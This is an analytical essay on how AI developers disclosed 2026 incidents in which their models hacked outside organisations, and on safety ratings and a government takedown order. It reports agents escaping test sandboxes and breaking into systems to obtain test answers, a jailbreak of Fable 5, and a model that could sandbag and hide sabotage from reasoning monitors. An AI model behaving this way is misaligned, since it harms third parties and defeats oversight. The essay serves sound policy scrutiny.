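Officials can suspend a dangerous AI model within hours, but they first have to learn what it has done, and often only its developer can tell them. In the spring and summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into other organisations' computer systems. The public learned of the break-ins days, weeks or months later. The developers had reasons to keep quiet, but in most of these cases they had also failed to notice what their models had done.

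### When silence pays

A developer that reports a break-in by its own model faces immediate risks. Customers may leave, victims may sue, and officials may ask questions. After Meta admitted in August 2026 that one of its models had hacked another company, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) published a letter questioning its safeguards, its monitoring and its decision to relax the model's guardrails during testing. Investors react too. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that share prices fell briefly when companies first disclosed that they had been hacked. But the organisation whose systems the model entered suffers most of the harm from the break-in and gains most from an early warning.

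A developer's incentive to disclose an incident depends on the chance that somebody else will find out. Suppose the developer loses 1 unit by disclosing voluntarily and 2 units if a cover-up is exposed, because people are angrier. If the chance of exposure is q, the average loss from silence is 2q, so the developer does better by keeping quiet whenever q is below 50%. At a 10% chance of exposure, that loss is only 0.2 units. Harsher punishment can change this, but at 10% the loss from exposure would have to exceed 10 units before a purely self-interested company would come forward.

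### Cyberattacks that American companies withheld

There are too few AI incidents for a statistical study, but the accounting researchers Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne have studied whether companies disclose ordinary cyberattacks. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises their work. They combined two databases to get 276 attacks on 156 listed US companies between 2010 and 2015. They classed an attack as withheld if outsiders discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. By this definition, companies withheld 47 attacks, disclosed 143 before outsiders found out or at the same time, and treated 86 as too minor to matter.

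The researchers measured the damage by how far a company's share price fell relative to the market. Shares fell by an average of 0.72% in the month after a company disclosed an attack, and by 3.56% when outsiders exposed an attack that the company had withheld. This suggests that companies hid the worse attacks.

Some of the larger fall may have been investors punishing the concealment. The researchers tried to adjust for this and still found a gap. They also used a severity index based on the kind and number of records stolen, which doesn't depend on how investors feel. Withheld attacks averaged 4.9 on its ten-point scale and disclosed ones 4.3, a modest difference in the same direction. Attacks that nobody exposed are missing from the data.

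Amir and his colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors had to be before managers would disclose. When a company says nothing, investors allow for a hidden attack, which lowers the share price slightly. Managers therefore gain by disclosing attacks that are milder than investors feared and hiding those that are worse. If disclosed losses were spread evenly from zero to the worst that managers would admit, an average of 0.72% implies a worst case of about 1.44%. Investors who saw a 40% chance of a hidden attack would already have marked the shares down by about that much, because 40% of 3.56% is about 1.4%. The researchers therefore estimated that managers kept quiet when investors thought an attack was less than 40% likely. Without the assumption of an even spread, the figure could be as low as 20%.

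Companies usually say they did not disclose an attack because it was immaterial, but the researchers think the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosure. The risk of lawsuits can also encourage disclosure. Companies in high-tech industries, which face a greater risk of being sued, were more likely to disclose. So were companies followed by more financial analysts, which is consistent with managers weighing the chance of discovery. A later study by Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded on their knowledge of withheld attacks, but were less likely to do so where state law clearly required them to report.

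OpenAI was a private company when its models broke into Hugging Face, so the findings about share prices apply to it only loosely. But it still depended on investors, and it was even harder for outsiders to monitor than a listed company.

### The disclosures of 2026

The table compares the cases. The third column gives the latest date by which the developer appears to have known.

| Developer and victim | Event | Developer knew by | Made public | Who prompted it |
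|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11 July | 18–19 July | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | The victim |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta: one company | Before August | Probably late July | 5 August | Unclear |
| Google: three companies | May | Probably late July | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal |
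| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 12 August | 24 September | OpenAI told the agency, and the prime minister told the public |

Hugging Face was the quickest to disclose an incident. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared in the same week that the company detected the intrusion, while it was still working out whether it had lost customer data. The company knew that an AI agent had attacked it, but not whose agent it was. OpenAI provided that information five days later.

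OpenAI's announcement seems to have led other developers to come forward. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began searching its records two days later. It checked 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The two victims it managed to reach hadn't noticed. Anthropic could probably have kept the incidents private, so its case is the best evidence here against the view that companies disclose incidents only out of self-interest. But OpenAI had already received the worst of the publicity, and Anthropic used its announcement to compare itself favourably with OpenAI, partly by pointing out that it had found its incidents through a proactive review.

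Anthropic had run the tests with an outside company, Irregular, which also worked with Meta and Google. Reuters (2026) reported Meta's confirmation on 5 August. It isn't clear what prompted Meta, but it may have been responding to journalists, because Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on people familiar with the matter rather than on a company announcement.

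Google confirmed its three incidents after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to similar ones. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Irregular said it had notified all the relevant developers in late July. Google's confirmation came on 18 September, after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal (Ortutay, 2026, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). The other companies' admissions had already given outsiders good reason to suspect Google, so if suspicion alone makes companies disclose, it worked slowly in this case.

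According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a public body with no AI product to sell, disclosed on 4 August that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Two companies had already disclosed incidents, so this case is weak evidence about whether public bodies are more candid than companies.

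### Late detection and late disclosure

OpenAI took ten days after the attack on Hugging Face to tell the public that its models were responsible, but it seems not to have known for most of that time. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's employees began to see signs of the escape over the weekend of 18–19 July. In its announcement on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That may be true, but if Reuters is right, the team discovered it only after Hugging Face had published its notice.

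Anthropic didn't notice the earliest incidents for about three months, then published within six days of finding them. It found all three within about a day of starting to look, in transcripts it already had, and acknowledged that it could have reviewed those transcripts more thoroughly. Nothing suggests that it avoided looking on purpose, but a developer that doesn't search its records won't find incidents like these to disclose.

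Google's delay was mainly in telling the public. If Irregular told Google in late July, the public learned of the incidents about seven weeks later. Google said it had contacted the affected companies, and if it did so promptly, its public silence would have done them little direct harm. But officials trying to judge how often such incidents happened lacked three relevant cases for most of the summer.

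The Medicare case involved both kinds of delay. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website where Australia publishes health statistics. The government said the agent had not reached any personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI's security team, reviewing billions of agent runs, had documented the incident by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. The company waited another 29 days before writing to the agency responsible, Services Australia.

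OpenAI sent its email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there first looked at it about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The documents also show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, according to the Associated Press' *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The 29 days support his complaint, but the government was at least partly responsible for the last fortnight, and Australia's security agencies had also failed to notice the intrusion.

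OpenAI said it had wanted to complete its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that the company apologised on 29 September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to members of parliament in October, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

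The wish for a complete account doesn't fit well with what OpenAI did in July, when it published preliminary findings about Hugging Face within days and said that doing so would help defenders. One difference is that Hugging Face had already made the attack public, whereas nobody in Australia knew that anything had happened. This is what one would expect if the chance of discovery affects how fast companies disclose. But the Medicare breach was also far less serious, and OpenAI was sorting through a huge number of old runs at the time, so its staff may have given the case low priority. Either way, OpenAI knew for those 29 days about a security hole at Services Australia that the agency was unaware of.

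Outsiders can sometimes detect incidents themselves. On 25 September OpenAI announced that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways, but that it had found no evidence of a compromise. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The two statements are consistent, but Transluce's gave the public a reason for concern that OpenAI's did not.

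### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, published in late August, contained evidence against the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes two episodes. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to AI agents moving through the company's network. The staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission.

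The report acknowledged that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response", while stressing that this was clear only with hindsight. That caveat deserves some weight, but the responders in June had correctly worked out that AI agents were behind the alert, and they made an error of judgement in letting the test continue.

OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face in mid-July at the earliest, so it could not have been hiding the attack in June. But it did know in June that its agents were breaking rules inside its own network. It had no legal duty to tell anyone, and a company that reported every such lapse would raise many false alarms. Still, a private warning to other developers might have prompted them to look for similar behaviour a month sooner.

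### Why California's law did not require a report

California's SB 53, the first state law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, this requirement didn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

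The exclusion makes sense if a test stays inside the company. Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour to measure it, and having to report every instance might discourage them from testing. But lawmakers seem not to have planned for a test that harmed somebody else. Members of the US Congress left a similar gap in a bill they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill cites the incident as an example of the danger but requires developers to report only events outside structured testing. The draft was written before the attack became public.

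Even under a wider definition, the 15 days would have run from discovery, so a developer that took three months to notice an incident could still have met the deadline. Anthropic published its cases six days after finding them and would have complied. OpenAI took 29 days in the Medicare case and would have missed the deadline, as would Google, probably, at seven weeks. Developers would also have had to tell only the state of California, not the victim or the public. KQED contrasts this with California's older rule that companies must reveal data breaches. A company hacked by an AI agent may therefore have to disclose the attack even though the company that ran the agent does not.

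On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or testing, and it wanted developers to monitor those models for serious incidents. It defined these as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. This definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover what the monitoring tool detected in June, when the agents appeared to be breaking rules only on OpenAI's own network.

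OpenAI opposed an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and supported SB 53 only after he had signed it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, found the company's account of its past support "a little funny" but welcomed its specific request. Sceptics could add that OpenAI made the request in the last days of the legislative session, when lawmakers had little time to act. A company that has already taken the blame for an incident also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to have to report theirs. That doesn't make the proposal a bad one, because honest developers no longer stand out as unusually dangerous if every developer must report.

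In September, OpenAI announced its own framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models act without authorisation, without waiting for the law to change. But the company can change the framework at any time, and outsiders cannot easily check which incidents it leaves out.

### The dispute over OpenAI's announcement

OpenAI titled its statement of 21 July "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation". Some critics thought this made a serious failure sound like a joint project. Combs reports in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that Timnit Gebru, who runs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "a masterclass in branding and marketing". In her account, Hugging Face had caught someone breaking into its systems and then found out it was OpenAI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life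 Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, compared the company to a chemical manufacturer whose product had eaten through its container and spilt into the neighbourhood. He said people would demand accountability from the manufacturer rather than marvel at the chemical.

Others thought OpenAI was showing off. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins described the statement as a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second. Heather Ceylan, who heads information security at the software company Box, thought both companies came out looking too good. OpenAI could display a frighteningly capable model while presenting itself as responsible. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, argued that talk of a model "going rogue" also shifted blame from the people who ran the experiment to the software.

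In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the journalist Casey Newton called the idea of a marketing stunt ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up involving law enforcement. He gave more weight to the suggestion that OpenAI might gain by presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power, but doubted that this gain could outweigh the damage from a model that might attack other companies. Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals.

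Newton is right that OpenAI did not invent the incident. Hugging Face reported the attack before it knew who was responsible, and later published a detailed timeline. Boasting about the model's abilities was also risky for OpenAI, whose own policy attaches demanding requirements to a Critical rating. But a company can exploit a real event, and OpenAI's statement did emphasize capability. OpenAI wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and said the main lesson was that safety must keep pace with them. Further down, it admitted that it needed better monitoring during tests.

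The critics' two complaints could both be true, because OpenAI could have exaggerated the model's powers and downplayed its own negligence in the same statement. The August report gives more support to the second complaint, since the July statement did not mention the alert of 27 June. It is unclear whether the people who wrote that statement already knew about the alert.

Some of OpenAI's critics objected less to its tone than to what it had left out. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former board member, and John Schulman, a co-founder, both asked for far more detail. Schulman wanted a transcript showing how the models had justified their behaviour. OpenAI promised a full report and took about five weeks to publish it. That report was more useful to outsiders than the July statement because it gave dates and decisions that they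 could compare with Hugging Face's records.

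## How AI companies rate the danger of their own models

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that it had reached a threshold in its safety policy. OpenAI's threshold was for hacking, and Anthropic's was for how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### From a rating to an obligation

OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The company's internal advisory group weighs the scores alongside other evidence and can ask for a deeper investigation, so a high score alone doesn't determine the rating. The highest rating is Critical, and a model's rating determines which safeguards it needs.

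A company has several reasons to rate a model low. Safeguards use computing power that could have served customers, and they can delay a release while rivals sell their own models. A written admission that a model is dangerous would help anyone who sued after the model caused harm. The admission might also lead to government restrictions like the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models.

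A company can also benefit from giving its model a high danger rating, which implies that the model is one of the strongest in the world. A high rating can earn the company a reputation for care, and lawmakers who worry about AI may then be more willing to let it help write the rules.

Whether a company is inclined to downplay or inflate a model's danger depends largely on what the rating triggers. A company that expects a six-month halt will want very strong evidence before it calls a model Critical. If the rating requires only precautions that the company has already taken, it adds little burden, and the benefit of the publicity may be greater.

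### Did the models behind the breach already qualify?

Under OpenAI's policy, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws, or zero-days, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised in the policy to halt development if a model met either condition.

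In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that the models that broke into Hugging Face had found and used a zero-day vulnerability. According to Platformer, AI safety experts said this seemed to meet the Critical definition. Casey Newton asked OpenAI whether it did, but the company didn't respond. It had told Fortune that it was conducting a thorough review.

One zero-day is weak evidence under the first definition, which requires exploits in many critical systems. The second definition fits better, because the models attacked another company to get the answers to a test without being told to. But OpenAI could still have argued that the systems the models broke through weren't hardened or that the attack wasn't novel. The policy also rates models individually, whereas several models took part in this attack.

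OpenAI later said that Astra was the first model it had designated Critical, and that Astra had no part in the breach. This implies that OpenAI had not given that rating to the models that did take part, and its announcements about Astra don't explain why. If those models qualified for the rating, OpenAI should have halted their development in July.

### Astra's rating and release

OpenAI was quicker to act on Astra and did not wait for proof, whereas the FAA waited for it after the second 737 MAX crash. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and it told the public the next day.

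| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's position | Work paused or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Reviewing the incident | Two-week pause in some training of its newest models |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Will revise its safety policy | Largest planned training run still on hold |
| 28 August | Still assessing Astra | Restarted a large training run |
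| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Some smaller experimental runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Astra is Critical but safe enough to release | Released Astra to the public |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence for the final rating. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

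OpenAI's case for releasing Astra rested on its safeguards. In a test of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve still got past Astra's own refusals, though OpenAI had other layers of protection. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

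OpenAI also disclosed a weakness in its monitoring. It watches for misconduct partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and it found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI stressed that Astra was less likely than Sol to break the rules in the first place, but monitoring was supposed to catch the cases in which it did, so the finding weakens the argument for release. Publishing the finding counts in OpenAI's favour, because outsiders would have struggled to discover it before the release.

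### Did the rating change OpenAI's behaviour?

Some precautions clearly followed from the rating. Once OpenAI thought Astra might be Critical, it began monitoring all of the model's work with software tools, not just training and tests. It also applied its strictest security rules to Astra. On 18 August, it reported that a significant number of tasks were still on hold because they did not yet meet those rules.

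The two-week training pause is less convincing evidence. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety concerns, but OpenAI said on 1 September that the pause came in the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. After that public failure, the company might have paused even without a rating system. OpenAI did tell reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

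OpenAI never fully stopped developing Astra. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted the large training run four days before confirming the Critical rating. The company can reply that its policy required a halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it had done so by then. That is a fair reading of the policy, but OpenAI both designed the safeguards and judged them adequate. A critique of the 2025 policy, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had already called the required level of assurance very unclear.

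In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after warning that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising the update. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* notes that most of the policy dated from 2023.

OpenAI said it made the rewrite because it needed a broader approach that covered training as well as release. The Hugging Face attack supports this, because it happened during a test. OpenAI had mainly monitored its biggest training runs and the models its own staff were using, and did not monitor every run in which a model had access to tools.

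But a company has the strongest motive to loosen a rule when the rule starts to constrain it. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its policy covers, and Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". The revised policy also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI admits doing so, doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk and stays more protective than the rival.

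Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic also loosened its rules in February 2026, withdrawing a promise to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. Anthropic argued that the world could be less safe if a careful developer paused while careless ones continued.

The changes OpenAI described in August mostly added precautions, so they don't look like a retreat. The rating did change how the company handled Astra, but the promised halt was only a partial slowdown lasting a few weeks. That flexibility may have made the rating more honest, because OpenAI would have had a stronger reason to conclude that Astra fell just short of Critical if that rating had meant months without revenue from the model.

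### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic worries that AI could speed up AI research until people can no longer understand or control it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach the company's threshold for this risk. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace at which its models improve, so that one year brings what used to be two years of progress. The doubling can be observed or expected, but AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and further acceleration must seem likely.

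Companies can set such thresholds at very different levels. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI rates AI research capability as Critical if a model is a superhuman research scientist or if, for several months, new generations of models take a fifth of the time to develop that they took in 2024. A doubling in the pace of progress could put Anthropic over its threshold while leaving OpenAI well below its own.

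Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, researchers' work must speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about four to nine times. These figures depend on a simple model and are very uncertain.

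Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI was accelerating its progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". It added that it was less confident than before that it remained below the threshold, SiliconANGLE reported. The definition had also changed since the previous report, according to the contents list of the *Risk Report* (2026).

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two, and the company wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

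METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says Anthropic had plausibly already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not. Anthropic also believed that its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Its public wording was therefore probably true, but it was a mild form of downplaying because it made the threshold seem further away than the company's own figures did.

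METR also spent 11 weeks investigating how fast Anthropic was progressing by October (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

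Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave Anthropic in control of the evidence about its own rating.

### What Anthropic told investors

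While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic revised its description of the threshold twice in three weeks. In its filing of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, days before its shares were listed, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

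The day before, Anthropic had published an assessment concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, because the assessment concerns a single model and the other statement concerns the company's future research. Zinner found no separate announcement of the change on Anthropic's website.

The last filing came five days after METR's criticism, which may have prompted the change. However, METR had questioned how Anthropic described progress it had already made, and Anthropic answered with a forecast. Zinner defends forecasts because by the time faster progress shows up on a benchmark, the research behind it is already over. But a forecast also let Anthropic avoid conceding that it had crossed the threshold earlier. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and wrote in a personal capacity, concluded from the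 public version that the company had already crossed it.

The share sale gave Anthropic two reasons to disclose this fact. Hiding an important fact from investors risks lawsuits, and disclosing this one could also attract investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that using AI to improve AI is the company's core business plan and that the first filing plays down the danger. But the filing also warned investors that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

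Meeting the threshold also did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, look for threats from employees and AI systems, and test its models more thoroughly. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic had little to lose from the declaration and possibly something to gain, so its admission is weak evidence that it would declare that it had met a threshold that required it to halt.

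### Are the warnings marketing?

People have suspected AI companies of using warnings as advertising since at least February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

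OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was largely a false alarm, but that doesn't show that OpenAI inflated the danger. Nobody had much experience with such models, and OpenAI presented the delayed release as an experiment in caution. But GPT-2 wasn't a commercial product, so OpenAI gave up little by delaying it, and even a company that privately thought the model harmless could have issued the same warning.

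Anthropic faced similar suspicion in 2026 when it restricted the release of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. In June it released what Axios called a safer version, which an Anthropic executive described as "deliberately more conservative". Outside evidence supports Anthropic's claim to have an unusually powerful model. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a person. The Decoder reported that an early version of Mythos was at the upper end of what METR could measure, because only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more. METR's result doesn't measure how much harm the model could do.

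The attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of danger, since the victim reported it first. OpenAI also said it was reporting Astra's two zero-days to the software's maintainers, who can check whether the flaws are real.

The restrictions on Astra cost OpenAI more than those on GPT-2, because it delayed releasing a commercial model and took on expensive monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that the company initially gave the most advanced hacking features only to a small group of testers, and admitted that its limits would block some legitimate security work. A company that wanted only publicity could have got it more cheaply. But Astra's public release came less than a month after the first warning, and limiting access can make a product seem more desirable.

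AI companies did not always choose the restrictions, which also caused problems for other people. Platformer reported that the US government had required companies to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of release. As a result, Hugging Face had to use Chinese models to defend itself against OpenAI's models.

The charge that these warnings are marketing is therefore weak when it implies that the hacking danger was invented. It is harder to dismiss for Anthropic's claim that its research threshold was met, because faster research is part of the company's pitch to investors, meeting the threshold required no pause, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence outsiders would need to judge the claim.

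## How governments act when a leading AI model is implicated

A government can overrule an AI company's rating of its own models. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models over a suspected weakness in their safeguards, although nobody had reported any harm. In July OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and the White House said it was monitoring the situation. Anthropic had been quarrelling with the Trump administration for months, so many people suspected that politics explained the difference. But the cases also differed in ways that could have led impartial officials to treat them differently.

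### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few organisations that use it to defend software against hackers. It released Fable 5, which blocks many requests related to hacking, to the public.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable and found what they considered a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about another matter, and they encouraged him to raise it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's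 Fable* (2026), which doesn't name the companies.

There are conflicting accounts of the next day. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said that officials called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that used export controls to require a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States or working at Anthropic, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

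The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, made the government's case in public, as Rozenshtein describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

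Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's two legal grounds. The first was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second was a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The law firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis but knew of no precedent for applying the rule to every foreign person. The Commerce Department had also advised businesses in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. One Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

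### The missing review

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said they didn't have to approve an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk.

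The lack of a review became harder to defend the longer the controls on Fable lasted. If officials thought hackers might use Fable that weekend, they had good reason not to wait for three other departments. But the controls lasted until 30 June, so officials had time to consult those departments while the model was offline.

Some evidence supports Kessler's claim that the order didn't depend on a phone call. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the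 government asked. Officials may therefore have been worried already, and the call may mainly have affected when they acted.

Kessler's bureau didn't do the technical evaluation itself. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that CAISI's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had supposedly failed.

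Outsiders have little chance of checking either account. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that by November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre will therefore find it hard to contradict the White House next time, though none of this shows that politics influenced its work in June.

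### How alarming was the jailbreak?

Critics mainly objected that Amazon's technique also worked on models the government had left alone. Anthropic tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and reported that they could find the same software flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration in Amazon's report of how to exploit a flaw.

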